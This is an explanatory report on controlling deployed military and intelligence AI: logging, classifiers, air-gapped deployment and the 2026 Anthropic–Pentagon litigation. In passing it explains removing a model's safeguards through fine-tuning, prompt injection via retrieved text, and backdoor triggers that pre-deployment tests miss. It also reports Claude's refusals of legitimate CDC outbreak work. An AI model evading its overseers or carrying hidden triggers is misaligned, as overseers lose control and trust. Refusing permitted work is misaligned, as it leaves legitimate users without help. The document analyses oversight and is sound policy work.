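# Monitoring and Restricting Military and Intelligence AI: What Control of Deployed Models Requires

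## What monitoring and restricting a military AI system requires

Military and intelligence AI is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use to sort information, plan operations, pick out targets or steer weapons. Its behaviour comes more from training on data than from rules a programmer wrote. The core of such a system is a model, which consists largely of weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. A model is deployed once an organisation uses it for actual work rather than training or testing it. Monitoring a deployed model means collecting and examining records of what people ask of it, what it answers and what it does. Restricting it means limiting its use through law, contracts, permissions or the model's own trained behaviour.

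Armed forces have used AI for decades. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) traces American use from a logistics planner of the late 1980s to Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017 to recognise and classify possible targets in battlefield data. (The department, or the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Each of these systems did one kind of job, whereas general-purpose models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can translate an intercepted message, summarise a file and draft a plan. Private companies build these models. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first banned military use of theirs but later dropped the bans.

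The military AI systems in use are more varied than the weapons that fire on their own, which public argument has mostly been about. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists 26 military systems with publicly documented uncrewed or AI functions. Seven are software for command, planning and targeting, and four of those were already deployed.

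### Who wants control

Four parties have reason to want control over a military or intelligence AI system, and they want different things. A commander is responsible for an operation while it is under way, and so needs a system that does what the staff set it to do and that someone on the spot can halt. The department (a defence ministry or the headquarters of an intelligence agency) buys the system, writes rules for thousands of users, and does not want to depend on a company's goodwill in wartime. Outside overseers (legislatures, courts and inspectors) want to know whether the department obeyed the law. They often start work months after the event and rely on whatever records the department kept. The supplier (the company that provides the model or the cloud service it runs on) has a contract and a reputation to protect, and may have few staff cleared to see what the customer is doing.

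These wishes conflict. A remote off switch controlled by the supplier would let the company enforce its terms, but a commander in the middle of an operation would see it as a defect in the equipment. Detailed logs help an inspector, but they also contain secrets worth stealing. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a military AI system is under control without saying whose control. The five principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 (responsibility, equitability, traceability, reliability and governability) mostly serve the needs of the department and its commanders. As Mishra and colleagues describe them, governability requires developers to build in a way to deactivate the system, but none of the five gives outsiders the right to inspect it.

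### The five requirements

To control a military AI system, any of these parties needs visibility, authority, the means to intervene, time to act and an independent check. All five are necessary, which is easiest to see by removing one at a time.

Visibility is the ability to see what people ask of the system, what it answers and what it does. An agency could have strict rules, a working off switch and a diligent inspector, but let its analysts reach the model through an interface that keeps no record. If an analyst used it to look up a former spouse, that would clearly break the rules, but nobody would enforce them because nobody would know about the search.

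Authority is the recognised right to forbid a use. A supplier's engineer may see in the logs that a customer is feeding the model lists of journalists, and may be able to close the account within a minute. But if the contract allows any lawful use, and this use is lawful, the engineer has no authority to forbid it, and closing the account would put the supplier in breach of contract.

Means to intervene are the tools that enforce a prohibition, such as a permission that an administrator can withdraw, a filter, or an off switch. A court with full knowledge of an abuse can order an agency to stop using a model, but if units have already copied the weights onto laptops that nobody kept track of, the order will stop only the people who choose to obey it.

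Time to act is easy to overlook because the other four requirements can all be met on paper without it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a weapon system that selects a target using faulty sensors, with an operator who cannot override it in time. That operator may well see the error and have both the authority and the means to stop the attack, but too little time to do so.

An independent check is verification by someone who does not answer to the people using the system. A department that logs everything and stops misuse promptly may report a year without violations, but so may one that does neither. A legislature cannot tell the two reports apart unless an outsider can inspect the logs.

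### Where the model runs

How much of this a party can have depends first on where the weights sit.

In the simplest arrangement, the model stays in the supplier's cloud, and the customer sends it requests and receives answers. The supplier can record every request, run filters over it, replace the model overnight or close the account, and the customer learns of most of this only if the supplier reports it. The drawback for secret work is that secret information leaves the customer's premises.

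In a government cloud, the model runs in data centres that a cloud company sets aside for public bodies. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic offered Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through a platform built by Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, on servers run by Amazon Web Services. Amazon and Microsoft also host Meta's Llama models on secure clouds for governments, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*. In such cases, "the supplier" is two or three companies: the developer that trained the model, the firm whose software the analyst sees, and the operator of the servers. Contracts and security clearances determine who may read the logs. The operator can generally tell which accounts are active and how much computing they use, even if it has promised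 not to look at the contents, while the developer may see nothing.

An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks. (A government cloud can itself be air-gapped, so the categories overlap.) Staff bring the weights in, the logs stay inside, and a new version from the supplier takes effect only when someone inside installs it. Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon depended partly on this isolation, because the company's models, including its government version, Claude Gov, had been installed on classified networks. At a hearing in March 2026, Anthropic's representative told the court that the company could not remotely disable a model, alter it or monitor its military use, according to the news site Parameter. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but by August the government no longer disputed that the company lacked such access.

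The military can possess a model without understanding it. The same representative pointed out that the Pentagon can examine any system before deploying it. But at a hearing on July 30, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This argument helped the government, whose case against Anthropic had come to depend on whether it could trust the company, but it is an awkward one for the holder of a model to make.

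The weights can also sit on the user's own hardware, even a small computer inside a weapon. Two techniques make this practical, and *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes Chinese defence researchers using both. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 13 billion weights takes about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 6.5 at 4 bits, which fits on a good laptop. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets an engineer alter a model with less computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a layer of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, using matrices of width 8 means training 80,000 numbers instead of 25 million. The holder of a model can therefore change its behaviour for far less than it cost to produce. Logs are available only if the device writes them and someone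 recovers it, and a drone that destroys itself on its target also destroys its memory. A remote off switch works only while the device has a radio link.

| Deployment | Who holds the weights | Who can see the logs | Who can update the model or switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cloud | The supplier | The supplier; the customer sees its own records and what the supplier shares | The supplier, at any moment |
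| Government cloud run with the supplier | The cloud operator, on terms set by contract | The department; the operator and developer as far as contract and clearance allow | The department and the operator; the developer provides new versions |
| Air-gapped network | The department or its cleared contractor | The department | The department; the supplier can only hand over a new version |
| User's own hardware, or a weapon | The user | Whoever has the device, if it keeps logs | The user, while the device is within reach |

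With each row down this table, a supplier has less visibility and fewer ways to intervene. The supplier is left with the usage policy, the contract terms on what a customer may not do with the model.

Once a company has released a model's weights to everyone, its usage policy does not enable it to monitor or stop military use, as the case of ChatBIT shows. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama using 100,000 records of military dialogue. They built ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence, and hoped to extend it to planning and command decisions. Meta's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but the researchers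 were running their own copy, which Meta could neither monitor nor shut off. The project came to light through a paper the researchers had published themselves. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", and said in a further reply, carried by Mobile World Live, that the role of a single outdated version was irrelevant compared with China's own spending on AI. Meta may be right that the tool matters little. Cheung notes that its makers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another modest model derived from Llama, using scores that measure how far a text overlaps with a reference answer, and Pomfret and Pang could not establish that anyone had put it into service. Even if the tool was weak, Meta had the authority to forbid its use but no way to detect or stop it, and Cheung calls such licence terms "paper tigers".

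Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and security agencies and their contractors, as Clegg announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). It later extended the offer to allied governments, as described in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). The ban on military use had mainly restricted those who were willing to comply. Export law does not fill the gap either. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that export controls generally exempt software in the public domain, and that authorities have trouble seeing transfers that involve no physical goods. The question is current again because Meta said in August 2026 that it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as Meta's most advanced model on the market.

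A supplier can monitor and stop a model on its own servers, but not one on somebody else's. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) suggests that this difference may matter less than it seems. It calls the debate over publishing weights futile, because an attacker with ordinary access to a model can use its answers to extract training data or train a copy. That argument concerns how capabilities spread, and it doesn't change how much control a supplier has over a particular copy.

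### The path of one request

Suppose an analyst on a government cloud asks a model to summarise last week's intercepted messages from a port and list the ships that changed course. Someone could record or block the request at several points before the answer reaches the analyst.

The first control is user permissions. The login system checks the analyst's identity and role, then allows or denies access to the model and to each collection of documents. It also makes the first log entry, recording the analyst's name, the time and the terminal. Permissions are an old and dependable restriction, but a blunt one, because they don't take into account why the analyst wants the information.

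The interface then adds standing instructions from the department and passages that a search program has pulled from the message archive. An inspector cannot reconstruct what the model was working from if the log keeps only the analyst's sentence. An adversary can also plant text in a message that the search program may retrieve, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. Khlaaf and colleagues warn more generally that commercial models expose the military systems around them to a wider range of attacks.

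Next, a separate program called a classifier can score the assembled request for signs of forbidden use. If the score is above a set threshold, the classifier blocks the request or flags it for review. Choosing the threshold is harder in an intelligence agency than elsewhere, because so much of the legitimate work concerns weapons, violence and named individuals. If the threshold is too low, analysts cannot do their jobs, and if it is too high, the classifier catches very little. The supplier sets the threshold when the model runs in its cloud, but on an air-gapped network the department can set it and can also turn the classifier off.

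If the request gets through, the model may still decline it. Refusal is trained into the weights, so it remains when the model is moved to a closed network or a vehicle, where the supplier's filters cannot operate. It is the one technical restriction that a supplier can send with its model, but the new holder can train it away. Pomfret and Pang recall that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI named "the removal of safeguards within the model" among the security risks. The model also has only the text it is given, so it cannot check whether a port described in a request really belongs to a hostile navy.

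A classifier can also score the answer before the user sees it, and the system writes the exchange to the audit log, the stored record of who used the system, when and for what. A useful entry holds the full input, the retrieved passages, the model version, the classifier's scores and the answer. Some misuse is visible only across many entries. One question about a person looks like routine work, but four hundred questions about the same person over a month look like surveillance. A filter that scores each request separately can't detect this pattern, so someone has to review the entries together. The reviewer also has to be able to trust the log. An administrator who can edit entries can remove evidence of misuse, which is why proposals for outside oversight often start with logs that reveal tampering.

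Human approval comes last. The analyst reads the summary and decides whether to pass it on. If the output is a proposed target, a more senior officer may also have to sign. Approval can block an output only if the person has the information and time to disagree, and people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. The record often ends at this step too. Once the analyst has pasted the list of ships into a briefing, an officer planning an interception three weeks later may have no sign that a model wrote it.

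### Meaningful human control

Most of the debate about people directing military machines has used a different term, "meaningful human control". The term goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. The UK government had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based only on its sensors as "only a small technical step", and as lawful provided that the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 replied that "human control" was too weak a promise, since a human sets some parameters for every machine. It asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested an object as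 a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must mean more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

As the phrase spread, UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, observed that people were using it without the words "over individual attacks", so it could refer to control over each attack, a whole weapon system or some of its functions.

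*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the fullest philosophical account of such control and sets two necessary conditions for it. One of them, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would respond correctly if the circumstances were different. It would have to register children at the target if there were any and none if there were none, and its behaviour would have to change if its commander's reasons changed. A system can therefore give correct answers and still fail the test. The paper cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but someone noticed that it was relying on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf.

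The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Control can fail without anyone meaning harm if no single person has both kinds of understanding. For example, the programmers may know the system's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate what the system can do.

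The two accounts differ on when humans must exercise control. Article 36 wants a person to initiate each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that people can exercise control earlier and from further away, through design, training and the decision to deploy, and they allow that a highly autonomous weapon might one day meet both of their conditions for control. They doubt that current procedures are enough. A general about to launch such a weapon would have to judge, among other things, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take over its software and whether the staff could shut it down at once. They also insist that control does not ensure good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack commits a crime while meeting both conditions.

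The standard barely applies to the analyst's question about the port. Article 36 requires information about the target area and a positive action to start the attack, but there is no target yet and no attack. If an attack does follow, the model's summary will have been one of dozens of earlier contributions, and the officer who gives the final order may satisfy all three requirements without knowing that the summary existed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues raise the same problem with labels such as "human-in-the-loop", because software that advises commanders can shape lethal decisions without executing them and so fall outside definitions written for weapons. They propose stricter oversight wherever machine learning is necessary to a system's function and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without a human overseer. That would cover software that recommends targets,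 but not a model that helps to watch a population with no strike in prospect.

Tracking and tracing apply more widely, since neither depends on there being an attack, but general-purpose models make both harder to apply. Testing for tracking requires knowing which reasons are relevant, and a model that both translates letters and ranks suspects has no fixed list of them. Tracing needs a person who understands what the system can do, and the Pentagon's lawyers have told a court how hard that is. Rules aimed at particular weapons also leave gaps. Khlaaf and colleagues show that American policy on military risks from commercial models concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on models above a certain size. It therefore missed intelligence, surveillance and the search for targets, the uses for which armed forces were actually deploying AI. Even if a model that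 reads intercepted mail never contributes to an attack, one can still ask who can see what it does, who may forbid a use, who can stop it and how quickly, and who outside the agency can check.

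## Claude on classified American networks, 2024 to 2026

Two lawsuits provide the most detailed public record of a general-purpose model on secret military networks. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models made for national security customers and supplied through partner companies' platforms. A year later the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products after a dispute over two forbidden uses, and Anthropic sued. The judges had to consider who could see what the model did, who could change it and who could stop it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with Anthropic on August 27, 2026 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sided with the Pentagon on September 25 (*Anthropic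 PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

Lin decided her case without a trial because the parties did not dispute the material facts. Much of the technical detail comes from sworn declarations by Anthropic staff, who had an interest in the outcome. The government had the chance to contradict them but offered no evidence against them on the central points.

### The safeguards on Claude Gov

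Lin describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: training that makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably, safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. Even if a user persuades the model to answer a forbidden question, a safeguard may still catch the exchange. Anthropic can also enforce its contract with the customer if it notices a pattern of abuse.

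Claude Gov had only some of this protection. Instead of the second layer, it had a monitor that scored prompts for risk and recorded the scores. The monitor could not block a prompt or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If the analyst who asked about ships near a port had instead asked for files on several thousand American citizens, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but the model would still have answered unless its training led it to decline. Someone who checked the scores could have discovered the request later, but Lin does not say whether anyone in the department read them.

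The usage policy was looser too. By January 2026 the version for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and launch the weapon. Lin calls the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it had no way to detect or stop either prohibited use.

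For a long time the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a danger. While they were in force, its security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

The best-documented case of Claude's restrictions obstructing government work happened outside the military. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was using the general commercial model, which refused some of its staff's prompts. Lin does not describe the prompts, but they may have been questions about how pathogens spread. Outbreak investigators have to ask such questions, and Anthropic builds Claude to refuse help with biological weapons. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and later wrote to the Pentagon that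 it was "almost resolved". Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence.

The government's lawyers nevertheless cited the episode repeatedly. Its relevance to Claude Gov depends on what caused the refusals. If a live safeguard blocked the prompts, the same thing could not have happened on Claude Gov, because its monitor could not block anything. But a model on a closed network could refuse in the same way if the refusals came from training.

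### Two uses and a deadline

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, extended this demand to all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

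Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's limits on surveillance and weapons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. On weapons, the company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. Amodei said both limits were based on how the models behaved in training and testing, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducted operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

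The Pentagon objected to giving a company any such say. In a court declaration, Michael described a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other part in operational decisions. Still, a commander would have had good reason to dislike this arrangement, since an operation can't always wait for a company executive's approval. Anthropic also could not see the prompts, so it would have had to base its decision on whatever the caller chose to tell it.

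Michael also raised an incident in which an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's performance, the law or morality. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop Claude's use in the operation, and before the ban Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

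On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were contradictory because the second implied that the government needed a model that the first implied was too dangerous to use. Lin later cited this contradiction as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage.

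Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The government had never before applied that label to a domestic company, as Lin noted in a ruling that month (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*). On the morning of March 4, Michael was still emailing Amodei about contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

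### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The designation was based on a four-page memorandum Michael wrote on March 2. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that Claude could "drift", meaning that its performance could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He did not explain how Anthropic could technically do any of this to a model the Pentagon was already running.

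Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. As Lin summarises their account, Anthropic's part ends when it hands a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The cloud providers and the department then test the model with prompts that imitate real work, comparing its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic answers questions and requests but does not conduct or supervise the tests. The model goes into use only after approval. From then on, as the company also told the court in March, it can neither control the model nor see what users ask it. It also cannot patch the model like ordinary software. To change anything, it has to train a new model, which must be tested and approved before it replaces the old one.

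The model also does not drift with use, because its weights stay fixed once training stops and nothing a user types changes them. Its answers may become less useful as new ships, units and code names appear that were not in its training data, but the model itself changes only if someone installs different weights.

The government's position changed during the case. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They were now worried about "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly build something harmful into a new version. Lin treated the government as having conceded that the fear of interference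 during an operation was unfounded. The government also accepted that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any.

Poisoning is harder to rule out than a remote off switch. A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally except when a certain phrase or date appears, and tests that never include the trigger would not expose it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each model on the tasks it intends to use it for, and that it had offered no evidence that those tests were inadequate. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new model, so it can decline one it distrusts. These points were enough to decide whether the government had grounds to punish Anthropic, but they don't show that the tests would catch a carefully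 hidden trigger. The same uncertainty applies to any company that replaces Anthropic, and Lin observed that many defence software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

The supplier therefore has no kill switch on this kind of network. It can refuse to deliver the next version, but the customer can keep running the old one.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lin, in California, heard the challenge involving a military procurement provision that Congress passed in 2010. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit. The two laws define a supply-chain risk almost identically, but the differences in wording proved important.

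| | Lin's ruling, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| How the court read the definition | It covers covert acts and hacks | It also covers open restrictions, whatever the motive |
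| Main technical evidence | Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model, and nothing suggested that it planned sabotage | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had blocked government tasks before |
| Free speech claim | The government retaliated against a critic | The Pentagon excluded a company that refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |

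Lin held that a company does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but it could not call Anthropic a saboteur without some reason to expect sabotage. She also found that the department had skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, an official outside the negotiation, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

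In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. They gave the words of the 2018 law their ordinary meanings. Burke Kappler explains their reading in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no implication of bad intent, and "deny" to mean only declining to grant or allow. On this reading, the court needed to ask "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

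Anthropic openly restricts what its models will do. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority found that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It added that the recent dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

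Lin mostly considered what Anthropic could do to Claude after delivery, whereas the majority in the other court was concerned with what Anthropic had put into it beforehand. Both can be right about the technology, because a model keeps its trained refusals even on a network that the supplier cannot reach.

Lin's findings weaken parts of the majority's evidence. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial product. The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, which the dispute was about, was in Claude Gov's contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Lin recorded as undisputed that, before any sanctions began, Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to the overseas operation. Anthropic also said that, apart from the dispute over usage terms, government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance.

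The majority still had a point about predictability. Testers can check a list of banned topics item by item, but if a developer trains a model to value privacy, nobody can predict exactly which intelligence tasks it will refuse. Tests before deployment cover the uses the department has thought of, and a war can create others. "It might not work in ways the government wants it to work," Katsas said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". But this argument also applies to Anthropic's competitors, as the government had accepted in California. To single out Anthropic, the Pentagon had to rely on the company's insistence on its terms and on the Pentagon's own loss of trust in the company.

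The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a broader case for the Pentagon, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology may endanger an operation without intending sabotage. This is a serious objection to depending on a single company. On the evidence before Lin, however, Anthropic could not alter or withdraw the models the Pentagon already had, so the risk lay mainly in future deliveries and in refusals built into the current model.

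Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented solely on the meaning of the 2018 law. In the passages that CCIA quotes, she argued that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under the majority's definition, she wrote, a contractor that is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She had likewise said at the hearing that she could find no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, describes her as arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the reverse of her position and probably a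 slip.

Her phrase "willing and able" matters for the technical question because Anthropic was willing to insist on its two prohibitions but could not enforce them on a classified network. It could only train the model to refuse some requests before delivering it, and the majority treated those refusals as part of the risk. If the ruling stands, a company that wants defence contracts has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, or at least to disclose them fully to the Pentagon. A commander may welcome fewer refusals, but they would be a loss to anyone who hoped that a model might decline an unlawful request when no one else was watching.

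On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

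Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal Lin's decision. Unless a higher court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Lin's ruling bars the Pentagon from forbidding its contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic, and bars other agencies from enforcing the president's government-wide ban.

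### What Anthropic could not see

The same facts that showed Anthropic had no kill switch also show that it could have known little about misuse. If an agency had used Claude Gov to sift the private messages of a million Americans, nothing in the system would have alerted Anthropic. The company would have had to hear about it from a partner, a journalist or someone inside the agency. Even its questions about the overseas operation came up in a conversation with a software vendor.

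A company that cannot see how its customer uses a model has few occasions to object. Amodei said in his statement of February 26 that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, but this is weaker proof of restraint than he intended. For the same reason, the absence of any recorded violation of the two prohibitions between 2024 and 2026 is almost no evidence that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies kept to them.

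The contract terms gave government lawyers and conscientious officials a reason to refuse a request, and they would have given Anthropic a legal claim if a breach had come to light. The Pentagon evidently thought the terms would constrain it, since it went to such lengths to remove them. But their effect depended on the customer's willingness to obey them and on someone else's willingness to report a breach.

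A supplier could be allowed to see more without being able to change anything. The monitor on Claude Gov was already producing risk scores, and a one-way connection could in principle have sent them to Anthropic while blocking instructions in the other direction. The department would have reason to object, because secrets can be inferred even from bare numbers. A sudden rise in high-scoring prompts at one command might indicate that an operation was about to begin. Sending the scores to a cleared inspector inside the government would avoid that problem, but the inspector would need to be independent of the people whose prompts were scored.

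### Removing Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude within hours of the president's order on February 27. That day, the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce, blocked access, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury had no Anthropic models available by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security set out to block Anthropic's tools at its firewalls.

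On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. On September 10 the removal was reportedly about 90 percent complete, but that figure does not show how important the remaining systems were.

Withdrawal took so long partly because Claude was embedded in other companies' products. Lin records that defence contractors were supplying tools that used Claude or that they had built with its help. In a brief to her court, trade associations complained that their members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government and had no clear guidance on products containing work done with Claude's assistance. Replacing a model that a contractor has built its software around takes longer than blocking a chatbot's web page, because the contractor has to fit another model, check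 that the results are still good enough and get the new model through the department's tests.

The six months are an imperfect measure of how quickly the Pentagon could act. On March 26 Lin temporarily suspended the orders against Anthropic, although she left the department free to switch suppliers by lawful means. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate exclusion under the 2018 law, citing the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon also wanted a smooth transition, and Hegseth had announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months. Ending the department's dependence on the model took half a year, though an administrator might have been able to cut off a particular group of users in minutes.

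There were also signs that the government did not want to end all its dealings with Anthropic. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that Anthropic argued in court that the Pentagon had also contradicted itself by barring contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying it to the department for up to six months.

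That delay would have mattered far more if the danger had been real. If the Pentagon had found a working backdoor in Claude in March, it would have had to choose between switching off tools its staff relied on during a war and running a compromised model until replacements were ready.

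## OpenAI's contract for classified networks and the "any lawful use" rule

The clause that Anthropic refused goes back to *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum that Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. He ordered his acquisition chief to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services and set a 180-day deadline, which passed on July 8. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

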